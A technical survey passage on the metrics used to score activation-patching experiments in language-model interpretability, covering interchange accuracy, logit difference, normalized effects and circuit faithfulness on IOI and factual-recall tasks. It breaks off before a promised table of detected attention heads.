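Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model switches to the correct answer for the source prompt, which supplies the activations. For example, patching activations from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Louvre is in" succeeds if the model answers "Rome". When an experiment copies only one piece of information, such as the order of two names, the correct answer is the one the researcher's hypothesis predicts for the patched run, which can differ from the source prompt's answer.

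### Who gets the credit at a threshold

Suppose a corrupted run has a logit difference of −2.5, and restoring the clean activations of any one of five components adds 1 to it. Assume that the effects are additive and that one of the two names always has the highest logit. Restoring the components one after another gives these results.

| Components restored | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
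| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

All five components contribute equally, but accuracy changes only when the third one is restored, so whichever component comes third gets the credit. In an ordinary sweep, which restores one component at a time, the logit difference ends at −1.5 in each run and all five score zero. Noising has the same problem, since removing any one component from the fully restored run leaves the logit difference at 1.5.

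A component with a large effect on the logit difference can also have less effect on accuracy than a component with a small one. If one component raises the difference from −2.5 to −0.1, accuracy stays at 0. If another then adds 0.2, accuracy rises to 1.

Averaging accuracy over prompts makes it change more gradually. If a patch adds $a$ to the logit difference on every prompt, accuracy rises by the share of prompts whose logit difference started between $-a$ and 0. Suppose the starting differences follow a normal distribution with mean −2.5 and standard deviation 1. Restoring the five components in turn raises accuracy by about 6, 24, 38, 24 and 6 percentage points. As with probability, the steps are unequal even though each component adds the same amount to the logit difference.

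Accuracy also has a ceiling. GPT-2 small already prefers the right name on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so noising a Negative Name Mover can raise accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Rank

Rank, the number of tokens with a higher logit than the answer, changes only when the answer's logit crosses another token's. In Heimersheim and Nanda's layer-by-layer plot for the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium, the rank curve jumps around layer 15, where the answer moves into second and then first place, but shows none of the other changes in the logits. The probability curve for the same patches jumps around layer 17, so the layer that looks decisive depends on the metric.

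The thresholds are also unevenly spaced. Most of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are poor continuations of any prompt, and their logits lie close together. Raising the answer's logit by 0.1 can move it past hundreds of them, while raising it by 2 near the top may not change its rank. Mean rank is therefore sensitive to a few bad prompts. If the answer ranks first on 99 prompts and has 5,000 tokens above it on one other, the mean rank is 50.

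### Two scores for the same patches

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, scored the same IOI patches with a continuous and an all-or-nothing metric. They wanted to find where GPT-2 small represents the order of the two names. Their prompts came in pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". "Mary" is the correct completion for both. The S-Inhibition heads signal to the Name Movers which position to avoid, so a patch that swaps this signal should make the model predict "John".

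They patched along single directions in the activations at the last token and left the rest of those activations unchanged. They found two directions with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. One is in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and the other is in the residual stream after layer 8. They derived a third from the gradient of the Name Movers' attention scores. They also split each direction into a null part, which a later weight matrix maps to zero, and the remainder.

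The continuous score is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), the share of the original logit difference that a patch removes. At 100% the two names have the same average logit, and above 100% "John" has the higher one. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts "John". The table is sorted by FLDD.

| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
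|---|---|---|
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction, without null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradient direction, without null part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned residual stream direction, null part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Learned MLP direction, without null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
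| Gradient direction, null part only | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction, null part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |

Apart from the ties at zero, FLDD and interchange accuracy give the same ordering of patches, but the gaps between patches can differ. Both scores fall by 34.2 points between the top and fifth rows. Between the sixth and seventh rows, FLDD falls by 32.8 points and interchange accuracy by only 3.8.

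Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several components often contribute to the same signal. A component that consistently removes half of the model's log-odds matters even if it never changes the answer on its own, and three such components together would reliably change it. On a typical prompt with a logit difference of 3.5, the learned MLP direction would cut the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 33:1 to about 6:1.

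However, this patch is also the paper's main example of an interpretability illusion. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model give the right answer, and Makelov and colleagues argue that the layer plays a negligible part in the task. The learned direction combines two parts, one that varies with the order of the names but can't affect the output, and one that can affect the output but normally hardly varies. The patch uses the variation in the first part to change the second, which changes the output. FLDD measures this effect correctly, but the effect isn't evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

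Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They also object that FLDD can be large when the prediction doesn't change. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, FLDD is about 50%. The arithmetic is right, but the example only works for a model that is almost undecided before the patch, which GPT-2 small usually isn't on IOI.

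A researcher using interchange accuracy would have dismissed the MLP direction, but only because its effect was too weak to flip the answer. The score doesn't detect illusions themselves. Makelov and colleagues also learned directions for single pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, which reached what Wu and colleagues call a seemingly perfect alignment score. Wu and colleagues consider those results meaningless too, because a direction trained and tested on the same pair only has to reproduce one answer.

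Wu and colleagues' own IOI experiments show the drawback of the threshold. They learned a direction for each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head had an interchange accuracy of 0%, including the S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Together these two heads stayed below 20%, while the output of the whole attention layer reached about 48%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the heads. The toy example suggests a simpler reading of the same numbers, that each head moves the logit difference toward the threshold but not past it. Logit differences for the single heads would help to tell the two readings apart.

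### Searching for components and testing a circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. Exploratory patching is used to find the parts of a model involved in a task, usually by patching components one at a time. Confirmatory patching tests an already proposed circuit, usually by noising everything outside it at once and checking that the behaviour survives. They recommend prompts that differ narrowly for exploration, to isolate what each component tracks, and prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis for confirmation.

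A search relies mainly on partial effects, and a score with a threshold discards most of them. In a confirmatory test, the researcher expects a nearly yes-or-no result, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that all metrics should then agree. They add that accuracy is in some sense the quantity of interest, because the behaviour under study is the model getting the answer right. The filter-head study used a logit score to search over single heads and a success rate to test the selected set.

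Accuracy can be too lenient as a confirmatory test when the model's logit difference is large. A circuit that kept only a third of the logit difference on every IOI prompt would still rank the same name higher every time, so it would pass a test that compares the two names even though two thirds of the effect came from outside it. A claim that the circuit is complete therefore needs a continuous score as well as accuracy.

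Two-way accuracy, like the logit difference, can rise when a patch damages the model rather than restoring the correct behavior. A patch that erases the information distinguishing the two names can raise accuracy from near 0 to about 50%. Counting an answer as correct only when it ranks first in the whole vocabulary reduces this risk, because a badly damaged model seldom ranks either name first.

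### Claims about what controls an answer

The best argument for accuracy is that it directly tests claims about what a model outputs. If a direction controls which name GPT-2 small produces, patching it should change the name. After the MLP patch, the model still didn't output "John" on 95.8% of prompts, so that direction alone doesn't control the name. The argument is especially strong for patches to the whole residual stream at the position where the model must hold the information. Partial credit is harder to justify there because no parallel component at that position could supply the missing part.

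Interchange accuracy comes from work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. A researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to some activations, and makes the same swap in both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the score as

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathrm{E}_i\big[\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{out}(N_i) = \mathrm{out}(A_i)]\big]$$

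where $N_i$ and $A_i$ are the network and the algorithm after the matched swap $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when their outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every swap takes its activations from the same input it patches into, the score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

In their example, the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes both match or both fail to match. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". Patching the first pair's result from the second input into the first input makes both results "no match", so the algorithm outputs "true".

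A network that works this way must also switch to "true", an answer that neither input gives on its own, so a patch can't pass this test by copying over the source prompt's answer. The algorithm has only an output and no logits, so an all-or-nothing comparison is natural. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that has perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs but fails under such swaps. This failure rules out the proposed algorithm for that choice of activations.

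Wu and colleagues add that at the maximum score, 100%, the algorithm is a faithful account of the network under the swaps tested. They concede that real networks seldom reach this, and say higher scores justify more confidence. As a benchmark, they cite scores of around 85% for Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, on a simple reasoning task. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies Alpaca, also calls interchange accuracy a graded measure of abstraction.

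However, the theory doesn't require a threshold. Geiger and colleagues treat interchange accuracy as a special case of a general recipe in which the researcher chooses a similarity function, a distribution of swaps and a way of summarizing the results. Wu and colleagues express enthusiasm for other metrics, including KL divergence. A continuous score also arguably describes behaviour when a model samples its words. A patch that lowers an answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.55 leaves accuracy unchanged, but the model gives some other answer 45% of the time instead of 2%.

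### Which inputs, how many, and how certain

An average of 0s and 1s doesn't show which inputs fail. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which the proposed algorithm holds completely. It counts two inputs as consistent only if patching works in both directions for every variable in the algorithm. An interchange accuracy of 50% could mean that the inputs form two equal groups, where every patch within a group succeeds and every patch between groups fails, or that successes are scattered at random. In the first case, the algorithm is right within each group, but the researcher has missed what distinguishes the groups.

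The number of patches matters too. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats interchange accuracy as an estimate and gives it a confidence interval. For $n$ independent patches chosen in advance, a conservative 95% interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

on either side of the measured value, which is 13.6 points for 100 patches. An interval of plus or minus 2 points takes about 4,600. This guarantee fails if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee's simplest interval that remains valid under constant checking is more than twice as wide at 1,000 patches, at 9.5 points instead of 4.3. A more elaborate version, which adapts to the variance in the data, cut the number of patches needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

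Small samples also affect studies that use accuracy to judge other metrics. On most tasks, Geng and colleagues judged circuits by how often their answers matched the full model's, including its mistakes. They paired each of 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so if each pairing gives one answer, changing a single answer moves the result by a third of a percentage point. In one experiment, they edited known circuits in pretrained models and replaced the activations outside them with activations from other prompts. When KL divergence favoured the worse of two circuits, the median loss was 1 percentage point, or about three answers out of 300.

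Geng and colleagues note that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer while a larger one elsewhere may not. Some of these disagreements may therefore reflect the coarseness of accuracy more than a fault in KL divergence. This can't explain all of them, since 333 of the 2,879 cases involved losses of at least 5 points. When they replaced the outside activations with zeros, the median loss was 14 points.

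## Dividing by a baseline and averaging over prompts

Researchers usually divide a patching effect by a baseline because the total effect of changing the prompt varies across models and tasks, which makes raw effects hard to compare. On the paired factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda used, the mean logit difference is 5.88 for GPT-2 large, 6.85 for GPT-2 XL and 7.36 for GPT-J. For a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, it is 0.5. A patch that adds 0.25 to the logit difference would hardly matter in the first three models, but it could be half of the behaviour in the last.

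### Where 0 and 1 lie

For denoising, the standard normalized effect on a metric $M$ is

$$\frac{M_{pt} - M_{cor}}{M_{cl} - M_{cor}}$$

It is 0 if the patched run scores the same as the corrupted run and 1 if it scores the same as the clean run. Noising starts from the clean run, so its mirror image measures damage:

$$\frac{M_{cl} - M_{pt}}{M_{cl} - M_{cor}}$$

Here 0 means the patch did no harm, and 1 means it did as much harm as changing the whole prompt. For any patched run, the two scores add up to 1. If a researcher keeps the first formula when noising, a harmless patch scores 1 instead of 0, so readers need to know the formula to interpret a heat map.

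Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. In denoising, a score below 0 means the patch moved the model further from the clean answer, as restoring a negative component does. A score above 1 means the model favors the right answer more strongly in the patched run than in the clean run. In noising, a score below 0 means the patch improved the model's performance, and a score above 1 means it did more harm than the corrupted prompt does. The latter could happen on the IOI task if a researcher corrupted every helpful head but left the Negative Name Movers at their clean values, so that they kept lowering the logit of "Mary".

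Dividing every head's effect by the same baseline changes only the units. The ranking stays the same, and so does the list of heads that pass the two-standard-deviation rule, because the mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor.

In other scores, 0 and 1 correspond to different logit differences. Makelov and colleagues used the fractional logit difference decrease, which divides by the clean value alone. Wang and colleagues scored their whole circuit by the share of the clean logit difference that it kept, and they didn't subtract a corrupted baseline either. The table compares these scores for a clean logit difference of 3 and a corrupted one of −3.

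| Logit difference in the patched run | Denoising score | Noising score | Fractional decrease | Share of clean value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 200% | −100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.17 | −0.17 | −33% | 133% |

A patch can produce a logit difference of 0 by erasing information. This counts as half recovery in the second column and no recovery in the last. The two scores agree when the corrupted logit difference is 0, which is roughly the case for a prompt with three unrelated names.

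*A Implies B* (2024) reports a "calibrated" logit difference that is interpreted like the noising score. It studies how Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, solve short logic problems, such as whether C is true given "A or B implies C". The altered question asks about a different variable, which changes the first word of the correct answer. The experiment runs the model on the original question, replaces one component's output with its value from the altered question, and measures the logit difference between the two answers. A score closer to 1 means the component contributes more to the answer. In Gemma-2-9B most MLP layers scored below 0.1, so the analysis concentrates on attention heads.

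KL divergence has a normalized form too:

$$1 - \frac{D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{pt})}{D(P_{cl} \,\|\, P_{cut})}$$

where $P_{cut}$ is the output after the researcher has cut off all the information under study, for example by running the corrupted prompt. For small logit changes, where the divergence is quadratic, this score rises faster than a normalized logit difference. A patch that undoes half of every change leaves a quarter of the divergence and scores 0.75, where the logit difference gives 0.5. A patch that undoes 90% of every change scores 0.99.

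The choice of corruption also changes the denominator. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the probability of the indirect object was 0.48 on clean prompts, 0.13 after Gaussian noising and 0.03 after a name swap. A head that raised this probability by 0.10 would score 0.29 with noising and 0.22 with the name swap.

### Mean of ratios, ratio of means

With more than one prompt, a researcher can divide each effect by its baseline gap and then average the ratios, or average the effects and gaps first and then divide. Suppose the metric differs between the clean and corrupted runs by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a patch recovers 2 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Dividing first gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, which looks like more than full recovery. Averaging first gives a mean effect of 1.1 and a mean gap of 2.05, for a ratio of 0.54.

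If $E_i$ is the effect on prompt $i$ and $G_i$ is the gap, the ratio of means is a weighted mean of the separate ratios:

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i G_i} = \sum_i \frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j} \cdot \frac{E_i}{G_i}$$

Each prompt's weight is its share of the total gap. In the example, the second prompt has a weight of 2.4%, compared with 50% in the mean of ratios. The next table keeps both effects fixed and changes only the second prompt's gap.

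| Gap on the second prompt | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 10.25 | 0.55 |
| −0.05 | −1.75 | 0.56 |

A gap is negative when the model favours the right answer less on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. A change of only 0.06 in one gap, from 0.01 to −0.05, moves the mean of ratios from 10.25 to −1.75.

Adding prompts doesn't reliably help. If the gaps are spread smoothly across zero, the mean of ratios has no finite expected value, so larger samples keep producing new outliers big enough to dominate the mean.

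The order of averaging can also reverse a ranking. Suppose head A has effects of 2 and 0 on the original two prompts, and head B has effects of 0.5 and 0.1. The ratio of means is 0.49 for A and 0.15 for B. The mean of ratios is 0.25 for A and 0.56 for B, because B recovers the whole gap on the second prompt, which is only 0.1.

### The IOI circuit, prompt by prompt

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed the faithfulness of the IOI circuit using both averages. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when a researcher patches away everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outside activations with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. They then divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average and found that the circuit kept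 87%. Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher result when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages.

On a few prompts, the circuit's logit difference was tens of thousands of percent of the full model's, which must be because the full model's difference was close to zero. If the full model's difference were 3.56, the average on this task, a ratio of 10,000% would require a circuit difference of 356, which is far outside the normal range. With a full-model difference of 0.03, a circuit difference of 3 gives the same ratio.

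Small denominators explain less of the spread among ordinary prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts, which leaves out the extremes, still covered a range of up to about 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They warn that a circuit can have a good average because very high and very low scores offset each other, and they want researchers to report the worst case as well as the mean.

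They also found that the score depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing parts:

- Cutting connections between components, instead of replacing whole heads, raised the score substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%.
- Activations from a single other prompt gave lower scores than averages did. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
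- Replacing activations at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the score.
- The score was higher when the subject came first in the sentence than when the indirect object did, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

Miller and colleagues trace some of this to how "everything removed" is defined. One of their examples is a tiny transformer that other researchers built by hand, so its correct circuit is known. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection count as part of the circuit. The choice between these two methods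 also determines what level of performance counts as 0 in a normalized score.

### An error 80 times the size of the effect

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues looked for the source of extreme scores on single prompts. Their main example uses GPT-2 small and sentences that begin with a plural subject, on the pattern of "The books from the shops". The corrupted version has a singular subject. The metric is the probability difference in favour of plural verbs. The full model's effect $Q_G$ is the change in this metric from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The circuit's effect $Q_{G'}$ is the same change when only the circuit's connections respond to the new prompt and all the others keep their corrupted activations. Unfaithfulness is then

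$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{G'}}{Q_G}\right|$$

and 0 is the best value.

A circuit built from scores averaged over many prompts might fit some prompts badly. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each prompt, with a target of 826 connections. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. When they varied the size of that prompt's circuit, unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 for a larger circuit, even though adding connections should bring a circuit closer to the full model.

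The probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's output can't differ from the model's by more than 2. For that error to be 80 times the denominator, $Q_G$ can't have been larger than 0.025. $Q_G$ is the full model's effect, so changing the subject from singular to plural moved the full model's score by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The denominator can't explain why unfaithfulness rose, because it is the same for every circuit size. The absolute error also grew 300-fold from 31 connections to the worst circuit. Wu and colleagues explain that a very small circuit can compute something quite unlike the full model and still happen to give the same output on one prompt. As connections are restored, the circuit becomes more like the model over the whole range of inputs, but its output on that prompt can drift away from the model's. They therefore also report a "pessimistic"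 unfaithfulness, the worst value at the given size or any larger one, which cannot rise as the circuit grows.

They object to the denominator because extreme unfaithfulness usually occurred on prompts where the full model's effect was near zero. When they instead measured the absolute gap between the circuit's output and the model's, without dividing, the error tended to be larger on prompts with larger effects. They conclude that a huge ratio doesn't mean the circuit's output is wildly different from the model's, and that the variation between prompts is largely harmless. The pattern held fairly well across their three tasks in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, though many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant.

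This is good evidence about prompts in general, but a circuit with an extreme score may still have a large absolute error. An unfaithfulness of 80 means an absolute error of 0.08 if $Q_G$ is 0.001, but 1.6 if $Q_G$ is 0.02, which is close to a complete reversal of the model's preference. A reader needs the absolute error to tell these cases apart.

By Wu and colleagues' own account of the mechanism, part of the problem also lies in the circuit. They score each connection by its contribution to the output, and for a set of connections that together carry the whole signal, these contributions add up to $Q_G$. The most important connections contribute much more on prompts with a large effect than on prompts with a small one, while the many minor connections contribute about the same on both. The minor connections therefore make up a larger share of the total when the effect is small. A circuit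 with a fixed number of connections leaves out more of that total, so it does explain these prompts less well in relative terms. Dividing by a tiny number then turns a moderate shortfall into an enormous one.

For whole datasets, Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of sums, which equals the ratio of means. They prefer it because it gives little weight to prompts where the model's output hardly changes, and because search algorithms also add up each connection's scores over prompts, so the evaluation matches the search objective.

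In the ratio of means, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the full model's effect is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both averages give a faithfulness of 100%, although the circuit is wrong by 4 on each prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by taking the absolute or squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's on each prompt, then averaging. The mean absolute error is in the metric's units, but dividing it by the mean absolute effect of the full model would make it comparable across tasks, and a single prompt with a small gap still couldn't dominate. In the example, this gives an error of 100%.

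### Relative probability

A small denominator also distorts a score that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan devised in 2023 to find out where language models do arithmetic. For a correct answer $r$ and the corrupted prompt's answer $r'$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{pt}(r) - P_{cor}(r)}{P_{cor}(r)} + \frac{P_{cor}(r') - P_{pt}(r')}{P_{pt}(r')}\right]$$

The first term is the relative rise in the probability of the right answer. The second is the fall in the probability of the wrong one, relative to its value after the patch. Neither term divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a value of 1 doesn't mean full recovery.

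Zhang and Nanda tested this score on GPT-J. Each prompt showed two solved problems and asked for the answer to a third, with numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. To corrupt a prompt, they either replaced the last two numbers with random ones or added noise to them. They then restored one MLP layer at a time at the final token.

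When the numbers in the prompt were replaced, the score had an extremely sharp peak, as Stolfo and colleagues had found. Zhang and Nanda attributed the size of the peak to the first term, which usually dominated the second. After the replacement, the model gives the original answer almost no probability, so the first term divides by a tiny number. Adding noise instead leaves that probability higher, and the effect was much smaller.

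Suppose patching one layer raises the right answer's probability by 0.01 and patching another raises it by 0.10. If the corrupted probability is 0.1, dividing by it gives 0.1 for the first layer and 1 for the second. If the corrupted probability is 0.001, the values are 10 and 100. The gap between the layers grows from 0.9 to 90, although the absolute increases in probability are the same.

The second layer still scores ten times as high as the first in both cases. On a single prompt, dividing by the corrupted probability scales every layer's effect by the same factor, so the first term gives the same profile across layers as the plain probability effect. Averaging over prompts can change the profile, because the average is a mean of ratios. Suppose the right answer has a corrupted probability of 0.01 on one prompt and 0.0001 on another. Layer A adds 0.10 on the first prompt and nothing on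 the second, so its mean first term is 5. Layer B adds nothing on the first and 0.002 on the second, so its mean is 10. Layer B scores twice as high as layer A, although its average rise in probability is one fiftieth as large.

Like the plain probability effect, the score has a lower limit. Its first term equals $P_{pt}(r)/P_{cor}(r) - 1$, so it can't fall below −1, but at a corrupted probability of 0.001 it can rise to 999. This term also grows exponentially with the log probability effect. It is 6.4 for a patch that raises the log probability by 2, and 53.6 for one that raises it by 4. This makes the leading layer stand out far more than it would on log probability. The layer at the peak may well be the most important, but the height of the peak is poor evidence of how much more important it is than its neighbours.

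### Normalized faithfulness in later work

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out a benchmark for comparing methods that search for circuits. For a circuit $C$ and a full model $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. This is the standard denoising formula with the circuit in place of the patched run. They chose it over the plain difference between circuit and model because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning.

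They also argue that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the parts that help the model do the task, and the other is to find every part that affects the task, including those that work against it. A circuit that omits negative components can score above 1, which is good for the first goal but bad for the second.

*MIB* therefore uses two scores, each computed over many circuit sizes so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. The search method builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. The first score is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. If one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size and another's had 0.5, their first scores would be 1.5 and 0.5,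 but their second scores would both be 0.5.

On the second score, randomly chosen connections got 0.75 for IOI in GPT-2 small, and patching each connection separately got 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 0.5 billion parameters, separate patching got 0.49, while the averaged-gradient methods got 0.02 or less. Mueller and colleagues suggest that separate patching did badly because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow. They add that it measures each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

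The areas give little weight to small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand. The horizontal axis is the share of connections, so circuits with up to a tenth of the connections account for about a tenth of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the connections and everything with 10% or more would still get about 0.07 on the second score.

The normalized faithfulness of an individual circuit can be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences whose structure is ambiguous until a later word settles it. For one type of ambiguity in Pythia-70M, a very small model, the circuit's faithfulness was 3.48. In a Gemma model, the circuits for two types scored 0.07 and 0.23. The paper takes the 0.07 as a sign that the circuit is missing many of the relevant parts. As the threshold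 for including a part fell, faithfulness approached 1, but slowly and unsteadily, much like the single-prompt curves that Wu and colleagues plotted.

Normalizing can't correct a metric's wrong ranking of circuits, because dividing every score by the same constant leaves the order unchanged. In the circuit comparisons by Geng and colleagues, KL divergence favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% of pairs from subnetwork probing and 24.4% of pairs from averaged gradients. Dividing each divergence by that of the fully corrupted model would not change these percentages.

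### Information lost in the ratio

A normalized score of 0.5 can correspond to very different changes in logit difference. In Zhang and Nanda's factual experiments with GPT-2 XL, each prompt in a pair serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. The mean gap between clean and corrupted logit differences is therefore twice the mean logit difference of 6.85, or 13.7, and a score of 0.5 is a change of about 6.9. For the four-layer documentation model, a score of 0.5 is a change of only about 0.25 if the corrupted logit difference is near zero. That model gets 56% of its prompts right, so the behaviour is already weak before patching. Reporting the gap next to the score would let readers see the size of the change.

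The denominator is also small for the whole dataset when the model does the task poorly, and averaging before dividing doesn't fix that. Mueller and colleagues say a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyses how it does so. GPT-2 small gets 92% of their IOI prompts right but no more than 10% on any of their other tasks, and they report its circuit scores only for IOI.

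Some researchers also drop the prompts that the model gets wrong, as Zhang and Nanda did for arithmetic. This removes most of the negative gaps, but a prompt that the model barely gets right can still have a small gap. Dropping prompts also narrows the claim to cases where the model succeeds, so the number dropped matters.

An average also hides prompts on which a circuit does the opposite of what it should. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb should be plural. They tested it on "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to "the parent" and should be singular. The score is the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect form. On the first prompt, the full model scored 0.353 and the circuit scored 0.336. On the second, the full model scored 0.120 and the circuit scored −0.224, so the circuit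 favoured the wrong form. Averaging the scores over both prompts before dividing gives 24% of the full model's score, which wrongly suggests that the circuit is weak on both.

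## Experiments in which the metric changed the finding

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study is the main direct test of how much the metric matters. On each task they compared metrics while keeping the prompts, corruption method and patched components the same, so any disagreement comes from the metric. Their models range from a four-layer transformer to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

Two metrics can lead to different findings because they rank components in opposite orders of importance, or because they agree on the order but place a component on different sides of a detection threshold. They can also measure different aspects of the output, in which case both results may be right.

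### The last token of the subject

Meng and colleagues proposed that models retrieve facts about a subject in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda re-examined this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They corrupted the subject and restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at one token position, then repeated this across layers and positions. For each position, they summed the effects over all layers. The table shows the total for the last subject token divided by the total for the middle subject tokens.

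| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

After token replacement, the last token has a larger effect than the middle tokens by both metrics, but its share of the combined effect is 81% by probability and 55% by logit difference. After Gaussian noising, the last token still has the larger effect by probability, but the middle tokens do by logit difference. Normalization can't explain the gap, because a constant baseline cancels when one total is divided by the other.

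The shape of the softmax curve is probably part of the reason. Suppose the answer's log-odds in the corrupted run are −4, and restoring one position adds 3 while restoring another adds 1. The stronger position raises the answer's probability by 0.251 and the weaker one by 0.029. The stronger position's effect is three times as large in log-odds but 8.5 times as large in probability, so it looks more dominant when measured in probability.

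Patching the middle tokens may also raise the logit difference by lowering the foil's logit rather than raising the answer's. In Nanda's "Colosseum" example, a patch can lower the logit of "Rome", the foil, while doing little to raise the probability of "Paris". This explanation fits token replacement better than Gaussian noising, where the corrupted prompt doesn't favour the foil. Plotting the logits of the answer and the foil separately would show how much of the middle tokens' effect comes from each.

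The correct ratio is not known, so the experiment shows that the metrics disagree but not which one describes GPT-2 XL correctly. The totals also include the first few layers, where patching has a large effect in GPT-2 on any task. Zhang and Nanda give no error bars for the ratios, which matters most for 0.77 and 1.22 because they are close to 1. The direction of the difference is more secure, because probability also gave more weight to the last subject token than logit difference did when they restored 3 or 10 layers at a time, and again in GPT-J.

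Other findings from these prompts didn't depend on the metric. With both metrics, Gaussian noising produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token, two to five times as high as the peak from token replacement. When Zhang and Nanda restored single layers instead of groups, the middle layers had a weak peak or none with either metric. The claim that the middle layers are special therefore depended more on the choice of corruption than on the metric, while the claim that the last token is special did depend on the metric.

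### Longer and shorter lists of heads

In their other experiments, Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads and applied their two-standard-deviation rule. In one task, a four-layer attention-only model receives a Python function and the beginning of its documentation, and has to predict the name of the next parameter. They corrupted 200 prompts by replacing that name in the function's definition with a random word, and patched each head at each token position.

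The greater-than experiment used 300 prompts, with the start year's ending changed to "01". The IOI experiment used 500 prompts, with either the first two names replaced by unrelated ones or the second "John" changed to "Mary". The table lists the heads detected with each metric after token replacement and marks the negative heads.

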